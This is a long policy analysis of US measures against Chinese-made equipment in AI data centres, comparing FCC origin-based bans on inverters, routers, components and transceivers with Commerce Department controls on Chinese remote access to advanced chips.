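# Chinese-made hardware in AI data centres that run on US technology: banning equipment by origin or controlling access

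## The equipment, the risks and the two kinds of rule

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised computers that train AI models and run them for users. The leading ones rely on chips designed by American companies, and US export rules still apply to those chips after they leave the country. Much of the equipment around the chips comes from China. Chinese companies also want to rent computing time on the American chips, which export rules restrict them from buying. US officials and analysts worry that China could exploit both the equipment and the rented computing time, and they disagree about how to prevent this.

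Two measures from 2026 illustrate the disagreement. In August the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, small modules that let servers exchange data over fibre. The aim was to prevent Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service, according to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report. The FCC left transceivers out of the equipment rule it completed in September, according to Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026). In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, controlled access instead. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced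 chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The FCC's draft concerned the maker of a device, while the BIS rule concerns the customer and applies equally to data centres with no Chinese parts. Both deal with US-technology data centres, meaning those in the US or abroad whose AI chips come from US designers or fall under US export rules.

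### Inside an AI data centre

The core equipment in an AI data centre is its accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units. High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the accelerator and holds training data and model weights while the chip works on them, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A compromised accelerator would therefore expose the training data and weights, which are the most valuable data in the building.

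Chinese firms have little part in this layer. Brackett (2026) points out in *Supply chain* that American companies design most of the chips and a handful of firms make them, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Brackett's worry is field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture and that are used in defence systems, telecommunications and some AI work. These chips are made on older production lines, where China has used state money to build very large capacity.

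Accelerators sit in servers, and each server's motherboard carries a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. It works separately from the operating system, and an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), explained that it keeps working when the server is shut down. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can change start-up settings, install firmware (a device's built-in software), control how the server boots, and report temperature and power draw. An intruder who captures the controller gains access beneath the operating system, at a level many security tools cannot monitor. Malicious firmware can also survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing a disk. Network cards, storage controllers and GPUs run their own firmware, with similar privileges.

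The makers of these server parts are harder to identify. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centre components as globally sourced, and one server may combine parts from several countries.

Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of accelerators, which must constantly exchange corrections to the weights. Short, very fast links connect accelerators within a rack, and switches connect the racks. Optical transceivers plug into the switches and servers, where they turn electrical signals into light and back. A single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). Data crossing the optical network, including parts of models in training, passes through these transceivers, but they cannot necessarily interpret it or send it elsewhere.

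Two Chinese companies, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centres. But the Chinese modules contain signal processors from the US firms Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and optical chips from US and Japanese suppliers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) explains that buyers depend on China mainly for assembly and testing, since most high-end lasers come from elsewhere. Coherent transceivers, a more complex type, come mostly from non-Chinese companies with factories outside China.

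Electricity reaches the site at high voltage, which transformers lower. Switchgear directs the current and cuts it off after a fault. Batteries supply power during interruptions, and inverters convert their direct current into alternating current. This equipment handles no model data, but it can shut down the computers that do. Damage to the right component can take a data centre offline for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Power equipment might also leak a little information, because attackers can measure the power use of hardware to infer secrets such as encryption keys.

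In 2021 the US National Intelligence Council called China the world's leading supplier of advanced components for ultrahigh-voltage grids, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate*. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* reported that Chinese-made transformers supply power to Colossus, the AI supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Harris and Harris (2025) in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, a study by the security consultancy Gladstone AI that the same article quotes, most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could be used for sabotage.

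Pumps, chillers and their controllers also do not store or run models, but densely packed accelerators cannot operate without them. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on power or cooling systems can halt service. It is less clear how much cooling equipment comes from China. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls on the Commerce Department to map the supply chains of AI data centres, which would help answer that question.

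### Data centres abroad

American law governs the equipment choices of operators in the United States, but an operator in Malaysia buys its transformers under Malaysian law, so an FCC ban on US sales does not apply to them. The US government's leverage over the Malaysian site comes from the chips. If exporting them requires a licence, BIS can attach conditions about the site's customers, its security guards or, in principle, the make of its transformers.

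Sites also differ in their surroundings. The Baker Institute (2025), a policy research centre at Rice University, warned that companies linked to China could influence power grids and 147 power plants across Southeast Asia. A data centre there could exclude every Chinese part on site and still draw electricity through a grid in which Chinese firms have a stake. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many new sites outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

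A data centre outside China may belong to a Chinese company. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply such a company with advanced chips, even when its facilities are in a third country.

### What China could gain

"Exploiting" a data centre can mean several things, and it helps to separate them by what the adversary ends up with.

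One possible gain from a component is information or control. Someone tampers with a device before it is installed and adds a backdoor, a hidden function that lets an outsider read data, take control or shut the device down. The result may be espionage or sabotage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* includes the corruption of a training run among the most damaging events, and this kind of sabotage could be hard to tell from an ordinary fault. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in very large data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks, and that defective chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning.

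China could also hurt a data centre by refusing to sell it spare parts. This risk comes from economic dependence and requires no backdoor, although the same supplier may pose both risks.

Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading closed model, one whose weights they keep private. An adversary who stole the weights would have the finished model without that expense and could run it without the developer's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The size of the files offers some protection. IAPS puts frontier weights at the scale of terabytes, too large to memorise and difficult to move unnoticed. A thief might send them out over the main network, the separate network that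 administrators use to manage servers, or a covert channel.

Weight theft differs from distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Distillation requires only user access to the model and does not copy its weights.

The last gain is computing power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that China's leading developers have repeatedly named limited computing power as a core constraint on competing with American developers. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country and use them to train a model or run one for users. The company doesn't break into any system and may pay full price, and it keeps any model it trained after the rental ends. US officials object because this achieves much of what shipping the chips to China would, and BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to bring controls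 on remote access into line with controls on physical shipments.

One of these gains can lead to another. An attacker might use a backdoor to steal a model's weights, and would then need enough computing power to run the model if it is very large. Still, a measure that prevents one of these gains may do nothing to prevent the others.

### Rules about equipment and rules about access

An origin-based ban excludes equipment because of where it was made or who made it, regardless of what the individual device does. These are separate tests, since a Chinese company may have a factory in Thailand and an American company may have one in China. The FCC used the place of production when it added power inverters to its Covered List in July 2026. The list names equipment that the government judges an unacceptable security risk, and new models of that equipment cannot get authorisation for sale in the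 United States. The entry covers foreign-produced inverters generally, not only Chinese ones (Morgan Lewis, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026). *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a wider shift in the list from particular high-risk suppliers to whole categories of foreign technology.

An access-based control limits which people and companies may enter a data centre, connect to it, maintain it or rent its computing, regardless of who made the equipment. These controls often depend on nationality too. The BIS rule on remote access, for example, depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. But an access-based control applies to the people and companies using the site, while an origin-based ban applies to the equipment inside it.

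"Access" covers three quite different relationships with a data centre:

- **Physical entry.** Builders, guards, technicians and contractors can touch the machines. Some of them could attach a device, swap a part or carry out a disk. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a proposal for sites that run models under very strict protection, restricts physical access as well as network connections, and accepts that this makes the sites unsuitable for general use.
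- **A vendor's remote maintenance.** A manufacturer or service company may connect from outside to diagnose a fault or update firmware. It rents no computing and never visits, but it may hold more power over a machine than any customer does.
- **Rented computing.** A customer sends work over a network and pays for the use of the chips. The rental may cover a share of one accelerator or entire physical servers.

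The two kinds of rule overlap most on remote maintenance. If officials distrust a Chinese-made inverter because its maker can reach it over the internet, they can ban the inverter or require the operator to cut the connection. Cutting the connection would not disable a backdoor that acts on a timer, and it would leave the operator without the maker's updates.

Renting out computing can also create security problems. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a customer who rents a whole physical server may be able to attack its firmware, and that a GPU can reveal one customer's data to the next if the operator has not properly cleared its memory. The current rules on rented computing therefore matter for security as well as for the supply of chips to Chinese developers.

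A single regulation can cover several kinds of access. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set new conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must list intended remote users with ties to China or several other countries, and verify customer identity checks, physical security, and limits on remote access and the transfer of model weights.

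Many participants favour some of both approaches. IAPS wants a security standard for AI data centres that would apply to equipment of any origin, and also wants governments to move the supply of key components out of China. The US government is pursuing both approaches through different agencies. Much of the argument is about which measure should come first, how far it should go, and which danger justifies the expense. The answers may differ for each of the three gains.

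| What the adversary gains | Origin-based ban | Access-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Spying or sabotage through a component | Would removing Chinese-made parts close the route, or would attackers tamper with parts from elsewhere? | Can an operator isolate a suspect device well enough to keep using it? |
| A stolen copy of model weights | How many plausible thefts depend on a Chinese-made part? | Can limits on staff, maintenance and outgoing data stop a capable state? |
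| Computing power to train or deploy models | Does the origin of the equipment affect who can rent the chips? | Can a data centre tell which company stands behind a customer? |

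## The case for banning Chinese-made equipment and the rules that do it

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who served in both Trump administrations, is one of the main advocates of keeping Chinese hardware out of American AI data centres. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in his testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that power inverters, transformers, optical transceivers and AI servers often come from China and that an adversary could compromise or manipulate them remotely. In a February 2026 Reuters story carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, he warned that data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty".

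Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, put more weight on economic leverage. He found it ironic that Washington was trying to escape Beijing's hold over rare earths while letting it gain a new one over telecoms, data centres and AI. The Foundation for American Innovation has a similar worry about transceivers, since eight of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese. Energy providers and telecoms companies also rely on these modules. FCC chair Brendan Carr has overseen most of the rules that act on these concerns.

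### What supporters argue and how critics reply

Supporters of a ban argue that inspection cannot clear every device, so operators have to decide which makers to trust. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the order that extended the agency's restrictions to components, explains that antivirus software, firewalls and monitoring tools generally cannot detect malicious logic built into a chip. Such logic can lie dormant for years, and an operator who finds it may have no way to patch it. Feith and Michael Sobolik, also of the Hudson Institute, told the FCC that buyers often do not know who made the parts inside a larger system.

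Industry groups objected that this reasoning applies to too many parts. ITI, a technology trade association, warned that broad component rules would cover harmless ones. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, wanted restrictions only on parts that can route traffic or read users' data. The FCC answered that a compromised chip could disrupt communications without handling user data, for example by causing power spikes.

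Inspection is just as difficult for chips from other countries. Chris McGuire, an analyst who supports the ban, told the FCC that a single actor anywhere in the design or fabrication chain can introduce a defect. That is a reason to prefer trusted suppliers, but it also means a device without a Chinese brand may still be compromised.

The case for a ban rests partly on Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so even a supplier with no wish to spy might have to help. The evidence behind the FCC's July 2026 listing of foreign robots also drew on China's vulnerability-disclosure law, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices to the Covered List* (2026). That law requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the government,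 which could then exploit them before customers have fixed them.

Critics respond that although such laws show what Beijing could demand from a company, Washington has published little evidence of actual demands. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies called the FCC's component rule politically motivated rather than a response to "specific, proven risks" (Ma, 2026, *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). Some companies also deny that the argument applies to them. TP-Link Systems, a California router maker that separated from a Chinese firm in 2024, told Reuters that it is an independently owned American company with US-managed software.

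The legal argument is hard to confine to Chinese companies, because Chinese law also applies to an American company's factory in China. Applied consistently, the argument would support banning components from anyone under Chinese jurisdiction. The FCC considered such a ban in July 2026 but declined to adopt it for now, because it had little supporting evidence on record and companies had described enormous practical difficulties.

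Supporters also argue that excluding equipment before it is installed is cheaper than removing it later. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies made this point in Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), urging a secure supply chain from the start of the construction boom. The property firm Jones Lang LaSalle expects US data centre capacity to grow by nearly 120 percent by 2030. Experience with telecoms networks supports Kaushik's argument. Congress provided about $1.9 billion to help smaller carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment they had already installed, according to *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

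It is already late, though, to exclude Chinese transceivers. They are widespread in American data centres, and the ban that officials drafted in August 2026 would cover only new models. Chinese experts whom Ma interviewed said that bans raise costs for American businesses and consumers, and that high replacement costs have stalled many FCC restrictions for years. The point about replacement costs arguably helps supporters of bans, since excluding equipment early avoids those costs. The cost of a transceiver ban would depend on how quickly other suppliers could expand.

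The last claim is that an origin rule is simple to enforce. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, wanted the FCC to reject any equipment containing a component from a listed company, rather than work out which components might have vulnerabilities. An official applying such a rule needs to know who made a part, but not how it works.

But it can be difficult to find out who made a part. FDD (2026) complained that manufacturers seeking FCC approval do not have to disclose the origin of every component without a radio function, and that the FCC had only partly closed this gap. It also warned that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the FCC apply different standards to exemptions, which could slow efforts to find secure suppliers. The FCC considers the burden of tracing parts reasonable because many companies already keep a hardware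 bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product. It thinks manufacturers should bear the one-time cost of checking suppliers because users cannot inspect the device themselves.

The Chinese government has responded by questioning US motives. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes "turning trade and technological issues into political weapons". After the FCC adopted restrictions on testing laboratories and telecoms services in April 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce accused it of overstretching the concept of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. The ministry warned of damage to global supply chains and promised to protect Chinese firms.

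American lawyers have also noticed an economic purpose. According to the National Law Review, a manufacturer of foreign-made routers apparently has to commit to moving production to the United States to win an exemption. That commitment could reduce dependence on foreign factories over time, but it does not make the exempted router more secure when it is sold. The condition is therefore closer to Pottinger's concern than to the fear of backdoors.

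### How the Covered List works

The main tool for restricting equipment by origin is the FCC's Covered List, which the agency maintains under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The FCC publishes and enforces the list, but the security findings come from Congress, the Commerce Department, an interagency group with national security expertise, or another security body named in the law.

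To be listed, equipment must also pose one of three kinds of risk: it may be able to read or redirect users' data, it may let someone disrupt a network remotely, or it may otherwise pose an unacceptable risk to national security or people's safety. The last category is broad enough to include robots.

The listing of robots and power inverters illustrates the procedure. The White House convened an interagency body, which sent two security findings to the FCC on 27 July 2026. The FCC's public safety bureau added both categories to the list the next day. Squire Patton Boggs explain that the bureau checked only whether the findings met the legal requirements, and had to list the equipment if they did. The FCC also cannot list equipment on its own initiative, so it can prepare a ban on transceivers but needs a finding from one of the authorised bodies before it can add them to the list.

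Listing takes effect through equipment authorisation, an approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC developed this system to prevent radio interference. Since the FCC implemented the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, listed equipment cannot get new approval, either through a certificate from a recognised body or through the supplier's own declaration that it complies. Telecoms operators also cannot spend certain federal subsidies on it. A listing does not by itself require a data centre to remove equipment it already owns.

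The rules affect new models first because the FCC approves equipment by model. A model approved before the listing keeps its approval, and its maker can generally continue to import and sell it. A new model or variant needs its own approval, which it cannot get. Morrison Foerster therefore advises companies in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that their main exposure is in their next products rather than their current inventory. 观察者网 points out that data centres upgrade often, so the protection for older transceivers would lose value as operators moved to faster modules.

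The FCC can also stop further imports and marketing of listed equipment that it has already approved, under a procedure that took effect on 26 December 2025 (FCC, 2025). In June 2026 it imposed such restrictions on older models from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Businesses could keep using equipment they had bought, according to *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026). Hikvision said the decision was politically motivated and had no technical basis.

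Another rule from October 2025 barred modifications to listed equipment. When the list began to cover whole categories of devices, this would have blocked security updates for existing foreign drones and routers, so the FCC waived the rule for software and firmware updates. The waivers for drones, routers, robots and inverters now run until 2029. Since May 2026 the FCC has also permitted some hardware changes to consumer routers because of component shortages.

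Manufacturers of equipment in a listed category can apply for a conditional approval, which exempts a particular product. The Pentagon decides applications for robots, and either the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can decide those for inverters. An applicant must disclose its owners, its directors, any government support, the origin of each component, and who controls the software updates. It must also submit a schedule for starting or expanding production in the United States.

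Applications for robots and inverters are due by 1 January 2028, but the reviewing agencies have no deadline to decide. Squire Patton Boggs found no provision for an administrative appeal. Some approvals have still come quickly, including those for certain Netgear and Adtran routers in April 2026, about three weeks after the router listing. Most successful applicants have come from the United States or allied countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

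### From named companies to whole categories

The FCC's first Covered List, in March 2021, included equipment and services from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Until December 2025, every entry identified a producer or service provider. The FCC then began listing categories of equipment by where they were made, while also tightening the rules for named companies.

| Date | Equipment affected | Deciding test |
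|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Produced outside the United States |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers | Produced outside the United States |
| June 2026 | Older models from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | Named producer |
| 22 July 2026 | New devices containing certain digital components | Named producer of the component |
| 28 July 2026 | Mobile robots and networked power inverters | Produced outside the United States |

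According to Covington's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026), the interagency finding on routers cited a supply-chain vulnerability that could disrupt the economy, critical infrastructure and defence, and a cybersecurity risk to infrastructure and individuals. The findings on inverters and robots cited the same two kinds of risk.

For inverters and robots, "foreign-produced" means anything that fails the test for a domestic product under federal purchasing rules. To pass, a manufacturer generally has to make the device in the United States, with American components making up more than 65 percent of the component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. A device that an American company makes in Mexico would therefore count as foreign, while one made in a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio might not. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the evidence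 behind these listings was nevertheless mainly about China.

The government has had to narrow several of these listings. Within weeks of listing drones, it temporarily exempted models on a Pentagon-approved list and those that met the domestic-product test. It later removed toy drones. In August 2026 it narrowed the definition of inverters to those that operate in parallel with the electricity grid and can connect to a network, and it excluded certain inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit. These corrections weaken the claim that origin rules are simple, but they also show that officials can fix an overbroad rule fairly quickly.

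These category bans have had little effect inside AI data centres so far. The router listing covers devices that people install at home, not data centre switches. The narrower definition exempts inverters that cannot connect to the grid, according to Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026). That probably exempts many inverters in battery backup systems, which supply the building and never send power back to the grid. A transceiver listing would be the first of these bans to reach the network that carries data between accelerators.

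### The rule on components

A company on the Covered List could not get approval for a new device of its own, but until 2026 another manufacturer could build the same kind of device around that company's chips. Carr called this the component part loophole. On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to close it.

The new rule covers "logic-bearing hardware components", which are mainly parts that use digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second. Almost any modern processor exceeds that threshold. The rule does not cover cables, housings or plain battery cells, but it probably covers battery management systems. The FCC also mentions servers' baseboard management controllers as parts that require logic.

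Under the rule, the FCC will not approve another manufacturer's device containing a listed company's digital component if it would refuse that kind of device from the listed company. For example, it will not approve a new Huawei router, so it will not approve an American company's new router that contains a Huawei processor. The restriction applies to new applications, and existing approvals remain valid.

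The FCC rejected FDD's proposal to cover every component, reasoning that nails, paint and plastic parts pose no particular security risk. It also left out software and firmware for now, citing a lack of support and the difficulty of enforcement. This is a considerable gap, because a foreign company could write a device's firmware without supplying any of its hardware.

The component rule covers only companies whose own equipment is on the list because officials named them as producers, not Chinese companies in general. Making drones or routers in a foreign country does not by itself make a company subject to the rule. The largest Chinese transceiver makers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, were not on the list when the rule appeared in the Federal Register in September, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

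Alongside the rule, the FCC proposed other measures, including disclosure of hardware and software components, time limits on approvals and new requirements for products sold under another company's brand. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026) gave 21 September as the final deadline for replies to these proposals. Component disclosure would address FDD's complaint that officials often cannot tell where parts come from.

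### The Commerce Department's powers and the shelved measure

The Commerce Department has separate rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). Under Executive Order 13873 of 2019, it can prohibit or set conditions on a transaction if the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and the transaction poses an unacceptable security risk. The department has used these powers to restrict Chinese technology in connected vehicles.

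For data centres, the ICTS rules have some advantages over the Covered List. They can distinguish a Chinese supplier from a Japanese one without first banning both. They may also cover equipment that does not need FCC approval. The FCC's authority here is over devices that can emit radio-frequency energy, so a conventional electrical transformer might fall outside it. Commerce can also attach conditions to a transaction, so the rules could support access-based controls as well as bans.

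The US Commerce Department had been preparing restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved them ahead of a planned April meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The Standard relayed that the administration had also put on hold a ban on China Telecom's US operations and measures against TP-Link routers, China Unicom, China Mobile, and Chinese electric trucks and buses.

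Reuters' sources connected the decision to the trade truce of October 2025, under which China delayed restrictions on rare earth exports. After the truce, leaders at Commerce told staff who handled foreign technology threats to concentrate on Iran and Russia, two sources said. The department replied that it was using its authority to address the risks of foreign technology. Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy US trade representative, said that China's ability to withhold rare earths "ties the president's hands".

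One source said Commerce could revive some of the measures if relations deteriorated. Meanwhile, the FCC became more active. In March it added foreign consumer routers to its Covered List, even though Commerce had paused its own action against TP-Link. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's rules raise serious questions about the future of the Commerce office responsible for ICTS.

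In the June testimony, Feith asked Congress to strengthen that office's position by writing the ICTS powers into law and directing Commerce to use them for AI data centres. Feith also supported legislation against remote access to American chips, so the proposal would combine an equipment ban with controls on customers. A statute would give the powers a firmer basis than an executive order, but an administration could still delay particular measures for diplomatic reasons unless Congress also set deadlines.

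### Government purchasing and the Pentagon's list

Federal purchasing law can also discourage the use of Chinese equipment. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying or using specified equipment and services from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It also limits the government's dealings with some contractors that use such equipment or services. A cloud company with federal customers therefore has a reason to avoid this equipment in its own operations, even though section 889 does not ban sales to private buyers.

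Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023 restricts federal purchases of products and services containing chips from three Chinese chipmakers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The main prohibition takes effect after a five-year delay. McGuire asked the FCC to put these companies on the Covered List. The FCC said it lacked the authority, but that a qualifying security finding about the companies' communications equipment would bring their chips under the component rule.

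The Pentagon's 1260H list identifies "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. In October 2025 Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended to congressional defence committees that eight companies be added, including Innolight and Eoptolink. The Foundation for American Innovation describes listing as a usual first step towards a ban on government purchases, and sometimes on purchases by the public. The 1260H list is separate from the Covered List, so adding Innolight would not by itself deprive its transceivers of FCC approval.

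### What happened to the transceiver proposal

Reuters reported on 4 August 2026 that the FCC had drafted a transceiver ban. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year, with immediate effect, but the sources said the FCC might still change or abandon it. Industry officials told POLITICO that the government could use its list of risky foreign companies and equipment, and that they were anxious about the scope (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*). According to 观察者网's account of the Reuters report, the government might first restrict all new foreign models and then exempt many suppliers from outside China.

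The FCC's September rules left out transceivers. Kwon, citing the South China Morning Post, linked the omission to the import restrictions under discussion in August, which made it look as though the FCC had considered the ban and dropped it.

The September rules were the component rule, which the FCC had adopted on 22 July, nearly two weeks before Reuters reported the separate transceiver proposal. 华尔街见闻 reported that the rule was published in the Federal Register on 11 September and would take effect 30 days later. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) also describes the September change as a restriction on components from companies on the Covered List. We can therefore infer little about what officials decided to do with the August draft from the rule's omission of transceivers as a category.

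The FCC's July order did not add all optical transceivers to the Covered List. Part of the confusion comes from the order's summary of comments from Feith, Sobolik and McGuire, who gave transceivers as examples of components that an adversary could exploit. A modern high-speed module probably meets the definition of a logic-bearing component, because it contains a signal processor and control chips, but the rule restricts it only if a listed company made the module or a relevant part inside it.

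The component rule was in force by 13 October, according to *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 中财网. Finished Chinese transceivers were still not on the Covered List, and American cloud companies were still buying them. Some investors worried that the rule might cover the chips inside faster modules because those chips operate well above the 9,000-cycle threshold. But speed is only one of the conditions, and the Broadcom and Marvell processors in many Chinese modules would not trigger the restriction.

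In September, Arnold & Porter still expected the government to use the FCC's Covered List for any transceiver ban. As of mid-October, the government had neither added transceivers to the list nor publicly withdrawn the proposal.

### Which transceivers would count as Chinese?

The scope of a ban would depend heavily on how officials define a Chinese transceiver. Suppose a Chinese company makes one module in China and another in Thailand, while an American brand hires an unrelated Chinese factory to make a third. The table shows how new models of each would fare under four possible tests. The last column assumes officials have named the Chinese company on the Covered List.

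| Transceiver | Made in China | Made outside the United States | Chinese headquarters | Named company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, made in China | Banned | Banned unless exempt | Banned | Banned |
| Same company, made in Thailand | Probably allowed | Banned unless exempt | Banned | Banned |
| American brand, made in China | Banned | Banned unless exempt | Allowed | Allowed, unless a listed company helped to produce it |

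A ban on modules made in China could leave the largest Chinese suppliers in the American market. Innolight has expanded in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024, and by 2025 its factories outside China could supply the US market by themselves, according to 华尔街见闻. The same ban would exclude an American brand's module made in China until the brand found a factory elsewhere.

The result for the Thai module is uncertain because production has several stages. 观察者网 warns that moving final assembly to Thailand may not be enough, since the FCC could also consider where the company designs the module and who controls its firmware and key technology. The definition for robots and inverters would not settle the matter, because it separates American products from all others and has no test for whether a foreign product is Thai or Chinese.

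A headquarters test deals more directly with control of the company, but officials would have to decide how to treat partial ownership. In April 2026 the Chinese optical company Tianfu agreed through a subsidiary to take 35 percent of a new joint venture in Singapore. SuperX, a Nasdaq-listed company, took 45 percent and a third investor took the rest. A rule based only on headquarters location would treat the venture as Singaporean. A rule based on majority Chinese ownership might not cover it either, unless the other shareholders had Chinese owners. A rule based on Chinese influence over technology could cover it.

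The ICTS rules are broader than a headquarters test because jurisdiction also counts. Commerce might be able to restrict the American brand's module because a factory under Chinese jurisdiction made it.

Naming a company on the Covered List would normally cover its subsidiaries and affiliates, including the Thai factory. Changing the label would also be a difficult way to avoid the ban, because the FCC treats a company as a producer if it has substantial responsibility for design, development, manufacture or assembly, and one device can have several producers. If the American brand hired the listed company to make its module, the FCC could refuse approval. The weakness of this test is that officials have to identify each company, and a new supplier can sell until they do.

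A ban on every foreign-made transceiver would avoid these questions at first, but it would block new models from Japanese companies and from American companies with factories abroad. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have to decide which models to exempt. To tell Chinese suppliers from others, they would have to look at who owns the supplier, where the components come from and who controls the software, much as they would under a narrower rule.

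The best test depends on which danger officials most want to prevent. If they fear that a Chinese company will put a backdoor in its firmware, they should look at who controls the design, and the Thai module is as suspect as the one from China. If they fear tampering on a Chinese production line, they should look at the factory, and the American brand's module is the greater concern.

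## The case for restricting Chinese access and the rules that do it

Banning Chinese transceivers, however officials define them, would not affect who may use a data centre. A Chinese AI company could still rent thousands of Nvidia chips at a site with no Chinese equipment, and engineers in China could still help to run the servers. Supporters of access-based controls argue that an adversary has to reach a data centre's data, controls or computing before it can do harm, so governments should restrict who can reach them.

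The US government has applied this reasoning most fully to rented computing through the BIS rule of November 2026. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called such rentals a loophole that China had exploited for years.

### The argument and the replies to it

Two cases from outside AI show how little the origin of equipment can matter. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful one. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, broke into American telecoms networks partly through known flaws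 in routers from Cisco, an American company.

Supporters of origin bans can reply that a factory is also a point of access, because someone who tampers with a device before delivery may never need to connect to it again. The Salt Typhoon case also shows a limit of access rules. They can restrict customers and contractors, but keeping hackers out depends on the operator's security.

Customers can also hide who they are. A Chinese company might rent through a reseller or set up a firm in Singapore with local directors. Megaspeed, which is under investigation over possible breaches of US chip controls, shows how hard it can be to determine a customer's nationality. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) describes it as based in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips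 abroad*, calls it a Chinese company and cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China.

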